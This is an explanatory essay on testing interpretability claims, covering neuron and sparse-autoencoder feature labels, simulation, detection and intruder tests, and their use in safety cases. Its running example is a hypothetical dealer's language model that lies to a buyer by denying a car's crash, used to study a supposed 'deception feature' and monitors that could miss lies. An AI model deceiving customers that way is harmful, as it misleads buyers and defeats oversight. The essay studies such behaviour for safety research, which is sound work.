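# Verbal Labels and Behavioral Predictions as Tests of Interpretability Claims

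## What an interpretability claim says and how it can be tested

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose how a network learns, but training sets its billions of numbers, and nobody knows in advance what any of them will do. Interpretability researchers look for parts of the trained network that correspond to something a person can recognize, and they report their findings in sentences such as "this neuron detects French text" or "this is the deception feature".

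A developer may want to cite an interpretability claim in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whether the claim belongs there depends on how it was checked, and researchers disagree about the right check. Some test the description, for instance by seeing whether it helps a reader or another model predict what the network will do. Others test predictions about the network directly, without using a description.

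### Looking inside a model

Suppose a car dealer uses a language model to answer buyers' questions and gives it each car's service record. A buyer asks whether a hatchback has ever been in a crash. The record lists a crash, but the model answers that the car has never been in one.

The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation. A neuron is a single computing unit in a layer and outputs one number. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an easy case in which a neuron has a high output at the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down moves the model's output toward or away from blue things. A researcher can then fairly say that the neuron corresponds to blue. However, neurons often respond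 strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated.

For that reason, many researchers work with features instead. They treat an activation, which might be a list of four thousand numbers, as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that they treat as one unit of meaning, and it can involve thousands of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions when nobody has said what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

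*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *f*, which is zero or greater, is the strength of that direction on the current token. A feature (also called a "latent") is active when its *f* is above zero. Training usually penalizes both the gap between *x* and the sum and the size of the *f*'s, so that nearly all the *f*'s are zero on any one token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features.

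*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in this training rewards a direction for making sense to people. A person or another language model names the direction afterwards, by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. The result is a label, a description in ordinary language of what a neuron, feature or activation represents or does. Suppose that feature 5118 in an SAE for the dealer's model is active while the model denies the crash. The texts that activate it most strongly are about swindlers, forged papers and cheating spouses, so somebody labels it "deception".

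To build a probe, a researcher first names a property, such as dishonesty, then collects honest and dishonest answers and trains a small classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. If the probe is accurate, the activations probably contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal state and observing the output. The researcher can remove the state (ablation), replace it with the state from another text, or add to it (steering). In the hatchback example, one could ablate feature 5118 while the model answers and check whether the answer now mentions the crash.

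### Three claims under one name

Someone who calls 5118 "the deception feature" may be making any of three claims. An activation claim is about which inputs activate the feature (5118 is active on deceptive text). An effect claim is about how the output changes when someone changes the internal state (the model deceives buyers less when 5118 is ablated). A content claim is about what the state represents (5118 represents deception, or even the model's own intention to deceive).

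Researchers in the field do not keep these separate. Barez and colleagues include two of them in their definition, which requires a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls any subspace of the model's representations a feature and leaves what it means, if anything, to be established by further evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the thing inside the model and sometimes for the thing in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content.

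The activation claim covers both specificity and sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues tried to establish what they call specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the text fits the label. If feature 5118 has good specificity but poor sensitivity, a safety monitor that relies on it will rarely raise a false alarm but will miss most of the lies.

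Joshi and colleagues rank effect claims using a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. The lowest rung is association. For example, 5118 tends to be active when the model answers falsely, which supports only an activation claim. The second rung is intervention, where changing 5118 changes how often the model answers falsely over some set of questions. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single occasion, such as the claim that this buyer would have heard about the crash if 5118 had been inactive. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above, and Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often describe associations in language suited to interventions or counterfactuals.

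It is easy to construct cases in which one of the three claims is true of 5118 and another is false. The feature might be active on nearly every text about deceit and on almost nothing else, while ablating it makes no difference to what buyers hear. A model can carry information, left over from earlier processing, that no later step uses. (The inference is weaker in the other direction. If ablation changes nothing, the model may still use the same information by another route.)

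Steering with feature 5118 might instead reliably make the model deny crashes, even though on ordinary text the feature is active whenever people haggle over a price, honestly or not. The effect claim would then be true and the activation claim false. Joshi and colleagues describe steering as evidence of a "control handle". A direction that works as a handle may mix several concepts, and it may change the model's behavior through computation that never occurs in the model's ordinary operation.

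The content claim can fail even when the other two hold. Suppose 5118 is active whenever the model writes a falsehood, and ablating it makes falsehoods rarer. Williams and colleagues cite the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief. Jokes, fiction, role play and error all produce false sentences without deception. If the dealer's instructions told the model to play a salesman who never sold a bad car, 5118 might represent playing a part. It might also represent a mismatch between a sentence and a document earlier in the conversation. Šekrst and Geld give a simpler example, in which a state is equally active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It could represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States, and its record of activity is not enough to determine which.

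Philosophers have long disagreed about how to settle what an internal state represents. Some theories tie its content to the inputs that cause it, others to the behavior it produces or to its relations with other states. Williams and colleagues report that several philosophers count information in a model as a belief only if the system uses it in a way that suits what the belief is about. The label "deception" is harder to justify because it also implies intentions, and whether language models have any is controversial. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to lying, warned of the difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying".

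A content claim can also be true while the matching activation claim is false. A smoke alarm signals fire even though burnt toast can set it off. Similarly, 5118 might represent deception and still be mistakenly active on some honest answers. Requiring a perfect match between label and activity would mean rejecting that label even though it was right about the content.

### Three ways of checking

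The quickest check is to read the label and judge whether it is plausible. "Deception" seems right because it fits the swindlers and the forged papers. Šekrst and Geld use Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between an explanation that convinces people and one that is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the internal state does in the model. An explanation can have either property without the other. Templeton and colleagues judged fit more systematically by giving Claude 3 Opus a rubric and having it rate how well a label matched roughly a thousand of a feature's activations. This method covers more text than a person would want to read, but it includes only examples on which the feature was active, so it cannot identify deceptive texts that the feature missed.

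A stricter check is to use the label to make predictions. In the standard procedure, as *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes it, researchers collect texts that activate the feature, have a language model write a description from them, and test whether a second model can use the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, list the main versions. In simulation, the second model estimates how strongly the feature activates at a particular token. In detection, it only has to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage, and in fuzzing, it decides whether one highlighted token activates the feature. Other researchers have a model write new texts from the label and check whether these activate the feature. All of these test an activation claim. To test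 an effect claim, a researcher can have the second model use the label to predict how steering will change the output.

The remaining option is to make and score predictions without a label, which can be called an explanation-free test. A person might pick out the passage that does not belong among several that activate 5118, as in the intruder test that Paulo and Belrose propose. Or a researcher might ablate 5118 on one batch of buyers' questions, measure the change in the answers, and predict the same change for a new batch. A label can still influence such a test, because a researcher who counts false answers after an ablation, rather than spelling mistakes, probably chose that measure because of the feature's name.

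Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which describes work from 2023, uses both verbal labels and behavioral predictions as tests. A human evaluator who did not know what was being compared scored how interpretable the features were, and a model predicted the features' activity from short descriptions. The researchers also switched features on artificially to see whether behavior changed in a predictable way.

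Scoring a label by its predictions yields a number, as an explanation-free test does, but the number depends on how well one model writes the description and another applies it. A low score for feature 5118 could mean that the feature responds to a mix of unrelated things, that the first model wrote a poor label, or that the second could not use a good one. Paulo and Belrose object to the procedure because it adds settings and prompt choices that have nothing to do with the feature but are likely to change the result. A high score is also ambiguous because, as Šekrst and Geld note, following the OpenAI researchers who introduced the method, it does not distinguish a label that captures what a direction does from one that captures something merely correlated with it. A label of the second kind may fail when the data change.

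Nobody in this dispute is against predictions, then. The disagreement is over what the words add to them. Barez and colleagues give a formula that comes close to measuring it, which they call explanation utility:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The measured value of an explanation depends on what the people without it see. In an invented example, readers who have the label "deception" correctly sort 80 of 100 new passages into active and inactive, where guessing would get 50 right. Compared with guessing, the label seems to add 30 points. But suppose other readers see ten passages that activate 5118 and no label, and sort 78 correctly. Compared with their score, the label adds two points, and nearly everything it conveyed was already in the examples.

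### Whether a meaning must fit into words

The choice of test depends on what it means for a feature to be interpretable. On one view, a feature is interpretable only if someone can state its meaning briefly in words. Paulo and Belrose find that the practice of scoring explanations assumes this view. There are good reasons for it. Interpretability is meant to help people understand the model, and people usually share their understanding in sentences. If an engineer says that feature 5118 is active on deception, a critic can challenge the claim without having seen the same examples. The claim also applies to cases outside the test set, such as a model negotiating a lease, and a safety case will often need to cover such cases. Requiring brevity is useful too, because a description with three pages of exceptions may be little more than a list of the data.

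Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that an interpretable latent can always be described in words. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating from non-activating examples. Much human knowledge is similarly hard to put into words. For example, people can recognize a friend's handwriting but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to recognize it. Barez and colleagues also allow for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description". Joshi and colleagues expect that some structure in models will require new words. If they are right, a test that starts with a written label will fail some orderly features only because English has no short name for them.

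Their criterion still depends on people, because a feature that follows a strict rule fails it if no human can learn the rule from examples. Such a feature fails the demand for a short description too. The criterion also covers less than the word "interpretable" suggests. A person who sorts the passages for feature 5118 without a mistake has shown that its activity follows a pattern people can learn, which supports an activation claim. That person may not know whether ablating the feature would get the buyer an honest answer, and could not say whether the pattern is deception, salesmanship or playing a part.

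## Labels on single neurons, from GPT-2 to Qwen3.6

Researchers labeled neurons long before they had sparse autoencoders, also using the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily this can mislead. They ran the same model, Google's early language model BERT, on four collections of text and found the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated each neuron they studied in the last layer. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to be about songs, and its top sentences included questions about the meaning of "Mad World" and of a Johnny Cash song. In passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with a date and then described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In sentences from novels, they described people taking documents and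 business cards out of briefcases and pockets.

Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' sets and in only 14 percent of the random ones, so the patterns were real. But a neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators also read the top sentences for random directions in BERT's activation space, which there is no reason to think the model uses as units, and both found a pattern in 82 percent of those sets. A shared pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a single meaning.

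Part of the cause is geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space (a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its activations alone). The sentences farthest along any direction in such a region are likely to be close together, and therefore similar. Some patterns did hold more widely. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's range for 27 percent of word-neuron pairs in the novels, and for about 7 percent in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to check every interpretation on several datasets.

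### Scoring a label by simulation

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labeling. They had GPT-4 write a label for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and they scored every label by simulation. Given the label and a set of texts, GPT-4 estimated the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between these estimates *s* and the real activations *a* over all the tokens:

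*r* = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*a*ᵢ − *ā*) / √( Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² · Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² )

Here *s̄* and *ā* are the averages. A score of 1 means a perfect increasing linear relation between the estimates and the activations, and 0 means no linear relation. For example, an invented neuron labeled "colors" might have activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 on the four tokens "the sky is pink". A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10 scores 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A simulator that also predicts some activity at "sky", with values of 0, 5, 0 and 10, scores 0.87.

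Few of the GPT-2 labels did well. About 1,700 of them, or 0.6 percent, reached a score of 0.8, the level at which Bills and colleagues said that, according to GPT-4, a label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, puts the share of neurons that the project found interpretable at about 1.7 percent by its most generous measure. (Nick Cammarata had started the project at OpenAI.)

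Each score is based on only ten texts, five that contain tokens on which the neuron is most active and five random samples from GPT-2's training data. The research group EleutherAI points out that the method favors broad labels. For example, if a neuron is active on the word "stop" only in some contexts, a simulator with a broad label could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. As an alternative, EleutherAI tried detection, an easier task that a smaller and cheaper model can do, so researchers can test each label on many more passages.

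### The best labels, tested again

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the 1,700 best labels, those that had scored at least 0.8. They interpreted each one strictly, to mean that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits the label and on no other string. To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To look for false negatives, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the label.

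On average, 64 percent of the strings that fit a label activated its neuron, and 50 percent of the strings that activated a neuron fit its label. Huang and colleagues call the first number precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. Templeton and colleagues, who study features, would call the first sensitivity and the second specificity. A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but did not activate on "Thursday" in another. The neuron for "color-related words" activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta", and it also activated in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

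Some of the difficulty comes from the vagueness of English labels. More than 30 percent of the GPT-2 labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. But the researchers removed ambiguous sentences from their tests, so vagueness can't account for most of the errors.

A label can score above 0.8 and still be wrong this often because its false positives seldom appear in ten texts. Huang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the simulation score can reveal this only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. Otherwise, the label can get a perfect score.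 Among the 300 labels, higher simulation scores did not go with higher accuracy (the correlation was −0.1). However, all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a range so narrow that it would hide anything but a strong relation.

The retest was harsh in that it counted any activation above zero, even though GPT-4 had written the labels from the strongest examples. A neuron that is barely active on the bakery sentence may have no noticeable effect there.

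Huang and colleagues also tested the effect claim, and the labels did worse on it. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, then replacing its activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron worked like this, so they swapped groups. For a concept such as numbers or locations, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had given them a matching label, swapped the top few percent, and counted how often the output changed as expected. On most tasks, picking neurons by label worked about as well as picking them at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Picking the neurons whose activations were high on the relevant tokens and low on others worked far better than picking by label. In the first layer, the 20 percent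 of neurons that correlated best with the concept accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

So a method that used no words was better than the labels at finding the neurons that mattered. It had an advantage because it chose neurons by their activity on the test inputs. Still, the information needed to find those neurons was available, and GPT-4's labels did not convey it. An engineer who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles locations would have gained almost nothing from reading the labels.

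### Two activations in a hundred

Averages can hide a more specific failure. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. A mode is one of the distinct jobs a neuron does. An example with invented numbers shows how such a neuron affects a score.

Suppose the neuron is strongly active 100 times in a sample of text, 98 times on Colorado and twice on the word "tornado". The label "Colorado" covers the first 98, but a tester who draws five of the 100 cases at random has a 90 percent chance, (95 × 94)/(100 × 99), of seeing neither tornado case.

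Suppose a judge now uses four different labels in three detection tests. The first test mixes the 100 passages with 100 random ones that name no state and contain no word ending in "-ado". The second replaces the random passages with 100 near misses that don't activate the neuron: 50 about other states and 50 with words like "avocado" and "desperado". The third consists of 50 storm reports containing the word "tornado", which all strongly activate the neuron, and 50 flood reports that don't activate it. None of these reports names a state.

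| Label | Random text | Near misses | Storm and flood reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| US states | 99% | 74% | 50% |
| Words ending in "-ado" | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Colorado, or the word "tornado" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Against random text, the four labels score within a point of each other, and "words ending in -ado" beats "Colorado". The near misses show which labels are too broad, but only the storm reports show that "Colorado" is too narrow. Someone who relied on that label to filter storm reports would do no better than chance. The 99 percent score would not have revealed this, because an average over ordinary text weights each mode by how often it occurs there. The same problem can affect safety cases, which are often about inputs that are rare in ordinary text.

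One remedy is to label and score each mode separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups and looks for a label for each group. With separate scores, the label "Colorado" would get 100 percent on one group and zero on the other. But the sample must contain enough tornado texts to form a group, and two in a hundred may not be enough.

### Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6

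Goodfire's researchers think that neurons are much easier to understand than the GPT-2 results suggested. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and in recent models both sides can be strong and may have different meanings. Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation is included. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Some of this neuron's jobs appeared unrelated only because the analysis tool had examined just the text before each activation, while the neuron was often active because the word "boat" was about to come.

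Tigges and colleagues ran a fuller set of tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. In their first test, which used no labels, they kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of the activations in the chosen experts on every token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, a label that describes those extremes correctly accounts for most of the neuron's influence, and errors like the bakery sentence may be harmless.

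Goodfire's AI agents wrote the labels by running experiments on each neuron, whereas GPT-4 had read a list of examples and written down what they shared. The study also traces which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. It groups these small circuits into modes, so two texts that seem unrelated can still involve the same function.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments to test and refine labels. GPT-5 first drafted four candidate labels for an SAE feature from the ten examples that activated it most strongly. For each candidate, the system wrote a text that should activate the feature, measured the activation, and then accepted, rejected or revised the label, or tried another text. One Qwen3-4b feature had an existing label, "English negative contractions using n't". The feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so the system narrowed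 the label to "can't".

Such corrections barely change some scores. In the layer with the "can't" feature, accuracy at predicting the features' activity on held-out text rose only from 0.65 to 0.67, while accuracy at writing new text that activates them rose from 0.09 to 0.28. These numbers are rough, with ten features per layer, but the difference between the two gains is consistent with the table above. A label that is too broad lowers prediction accuracy only slightly when the test texts rarely contain near misses.

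In Goodfire's detection test, a judge model given a neuron's label could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that the labels carry information about the neurons, and far more than most of the GPT-2 labels did. But the test doesn't show whether a label says "Colorado" when it should say "US states", or the reverse, and it misses any mode too rare to appear in the test passages.

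The simulation test is stricter. The judge estimated a neuron's activation on each token, for strong activations only, and the researchers measured how much these estimates could repair the damage from ablating the neuron. The estimates repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. (In invented units, if ablation raises the loss by 100 and at most 80 of that can be repaired, the estimates repaired about 58.) This improves on a plain correlation because a mistake counts in proportion to its effect on the model's predictions. But it only partly tests the claim about the neuron's effect. The judge has to estimate when the neuron is active and how strongly, but the model's own weights determine what the neuron then does to the output, so a judge could get a perfect score without being able to predict that effect.

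In the last test, a model read the label and wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A label that merely fit one dataset, like "songs" for BERT's neuron 221, would be unlikely to help a model do that. However, the test only covers activations above those the neuron reaches in ordinary use, and it does not measure misses. For example, the model could exceed the corpus maximum with a paragraph of Colorado place names without showing how the neuron responds to tornadoes.

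Two replies appeared within weeks on the forum LessWrong. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and would like to see the methods tried on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes judging an interpretation by whether it predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. Interpretability is supposed to help with behavior that nobody anticipated, so results on familiar text are the least useful. Bolukbasi and colleagues had given a milder version of this advice five years earlier.

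The other reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), addresses the claim that few neurons matter at a time. Goodfire left untouched one expert that processes every token. Once that expert is included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to hold the rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent to 12 percent, still above the original 7.8 percent. Across 23 open models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000, and each of those neurons would need a correct label.

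inneratom-ai also found that an expert's neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. If the same is true of Qwen3.6, some labels there would be accurate only given the router's sorting. It may not be, because in that model the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check.

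### Labels for what a neuron adds

Every label so far describes when a neuron is active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work from an Anthropic fellowship program, focuses on what the neuron contributes. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, *w*, called its output vector. When its activation is *a*, it adds *a* × *w* to the running total that later layers read. *Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as working like a steering vector that the context switches on.

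Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. The existing automated label, which describes when the neuron is active, does not mention John.

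The pipeline that produced that label generated several candidates for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Selecting more strictly on that score could not have brought "John" into the label, because the score does not depend on what the neuron adds.

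Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to label a neuron or feature by its effect on the model's output. The first, which takes less compute, multiplies its output vector by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns an internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An explainer model then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second sets the neuron or feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random snippets of text, and the label is written from the tokens whose scores change most. The text that activates a feature matters as well as its effect on the output. For example, one of their features is active on text about business and finance and promotes the idea of war. Only the two facts together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

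They compared the labels on two tests. In the input test, a model reads a label and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate the neuron more on average. In the output test, a judge sees three batches of text, one written while the researchers amplified the labeled neuron and two written while they amplified other neurons, and picks the batch that fits the label.

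On neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 86 percent of ordinary input-based labels passed the input test, as did 90 percent of those selected by simulation score and 71 percent of labels from the unembedding matrix. A label with no information would pass about half the time. On the output test, the unembedding labels did better than both groups of input-based labels. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. The output test is a weak check of a claim about a neuron's effect, because the judge only has to pick the right answer over two random alternatives, and the amplified activations may be far above those in ordinary text.

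The unembedding shortcut also ignores every layer between the neuron and the output. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes the same shortcut applied to a whole activation, called the "logit lens". It shows which token the model would produce if all the later layers contributed nothing. This approximation may be close for a neuron near the end of the model, but it can be badly off for an early one.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a correction for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" at a given point. A researcher works out how a tiny change in the activation at layer ℓ would change the final layer. The answer is a matrix of slopes (the Jacobian). Averaging it over many positions in many texts gives one matrix *J*ℓ per layer. For a neuron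 with output vector *w*, leaving out a normalization step, the readout is

token scores ≈ *W* *J*ℓ *w*

where *W* is the unembedding matrix. The tokens with the highest scores are those that the neuron tends to promote when its activation is positive. The sign matters. Neuron 2760 contributes through its negative activations, so it adds −*w*, and a reader who took only the top of the list for *w* would find what the neuron suppresses.

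Producing this list doesn't require a model to write anything, which avoids one source of error in automated labels, but the average can still be wrong for a particular text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy slopes that corrupt the average, and they built a version that sorts activations into clusters and largely discards the bad ones. The list also contains only single tokens, such as "John", so a label like "war, in a business setting" requires someone to interpret several of them.

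Shone and Dunlap therefore treat their readings of output vectors as hypotheses, which they test by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. They report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because that rate is an average, it could hide a rare mode, just as a detection score can. Knowing that neuron 2760 adds "John" also doesn't tell us when it will do so. Two contexts are too few to say whether it would also be active on John Lennon, so that has to be tested by measuring its activation on such inputs.

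An output label can also be right without predicting much about the model's answers. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If one ablated neuron 2760 and asked the model who wrote the fourth Gospel, other neurons might well still supply the answer "John".

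## Sparse autoencoder features tested with examples in place of words

Researchers score labels for SAE features in the same ways as labels for neurons, but a low score is harder to interpret. A neuron is part of the model, so if a label predicts its activity badly, the label is wrong. An SAE feature is only an approximation of something in the model. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* points out that when a label fails, a researcher may be unable to tell whether the label is inaccurate or the feature is defective and stays inactive on text that should activate it.

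Sometimes a bad label is clearly the reason a feature fails a test. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Gemma 2 9B whose existing label was about coding syntax and web development. A text written from that label, about a button on a web page, did not activate the feature. A new label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from it produced an activation of 136, well above the feature's listed maximum of 81. Someone who tested only the first label might have concluded that the feature was meaningless.

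### The trouble with labels

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, of EleutherAI, had seen labels fail on a larger scale when they tried to replace part of a model with predictions made from labels (*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, 2025). They worked on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, and first swapped the layer's block of neurons for a transcoder, which is built like an SAE but predicts the block's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on any token. Llama 3 8B then used each feature's label to estimate, on a scale from zero to ten, how active the feature was on the last token of a passage. The researchers rescaled the estimates to match the usual spread of real activations, kept the 32 largest, and ran the rest of the model on the result.

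The model then predicted text about as badly as it did with the block's output set to zero. Its loss was that of a Pythia model after only 10 to 15 percent of its training data. The same experiment with an SAE gave similar results.

The main problem was false positives. Suppose the predictor is right about 99 percent of the inactive features. It still marks about 1 percent of 32,736 features as active by mistake, which is roughly 330 features, ten times the number that are really active. The actual figure was about 80 percent, or some 6,500 mistakes per token. Rescaling removed many of these, but it also removed many correct predictions. A label that correctly rules out 80 percent of inactive passages would look respectable in a detection test, where half the passages are activating ones. (Goodfire's more successful estimates for Qwen3.6 covered only strong activations.)

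Paulo and Belrose concluded that the labels were not detailed enough. But the experiment could not show whether better labels existed, or whether a stronger model than Llama 3 8B could have used the existing ones. They later listed other choices that can affect a label's score: the number and kind of examples the explainer sees, whether it reasons step by step, how the prompt marks the active tokens, and how long the label may be.

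Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They scored about 250 features per experiment in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changed one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

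A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. For detection, rewording the label gave 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other, and having a different model write the label gave 0.75 and 0.85. But drawing a different random sample of activating examples gave only 0.18 and 0.07. For fuzzing, the values were low even when only the wording of the label changed (0.24 and 0.27).

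The label adds noise, but for detection it adds much less than the choice of examples does. A test without labels also has to choose examples, but it can reduce the noise from that choice by using many of them. Van der Ben and colleagues did not measure how well this works for the test that Paulo and Belrose proposed.

### Finding the intruder

Intruder detection needs only passages of text and a judge. A researcher runs the model and the SAE over a corpus, collects 32-token passages that activate a feature, and sorts them into deciles by activation strength. Each trial uses four passages from the same decile and a fifth, the intruder, that activates other features but not this one.

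Double angle brackets mark the active tokens in the four activating passages. The researcher also marks random tokens in the intruder, so that a lack of marks doesn't give it away. The intruder gets the average number of marks in the other four passages, rounded down. The judge sees all five passages as a numbered list and picks the intruder. A model acting as judge first gets a few practice examples.

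Here is an invented trial for feature 5118, the supposed deception feature from the hatchback example, with bold type for the marks:

1. The seller had **forged** the inspection papers before the buyer arrived.
2. She told the insurer the ring was **stolen** and **hid** it in a drawer.
3. The committee moved its **vote** on the parking rules to Thursday.
4. He **pretended** to be a doctor so that the clinic would let him in.
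5. The letter **promised** a **prize** that **never** existed.

The activating passages have one, two, one and three marked words, an average of 1.75, so the intruder gets one marked word. The right answer is 3. Guessing gives 20 percent accuracy. The feature's score is the judge's accuracy over many such trials, averaged over the deciles.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of the language model SmolLM2 135M and did the human judging themselves. In their 2025 preprint, which covers 56 features, they found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average and 78 percent of the time on the highest deciles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with theirs. The final version, published in 2026, extends the human test to 105 features. The results were nearly the same, with 64 percent on average, 78 percent on the highest deciles and a rank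 correlation of 0.83. About a third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent.

These averages are good evidence that people can often learn a feature's pattern from a few examples. Scores for individual features are much less precise, because the human judges usually saw only 10 to 20 trials for each. Someone who guessed on ten trials would get at least four right about 12 percent of the time. The judges had also designed the test and knew a lot about SAEs. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87, but each feature got only three to five trials.

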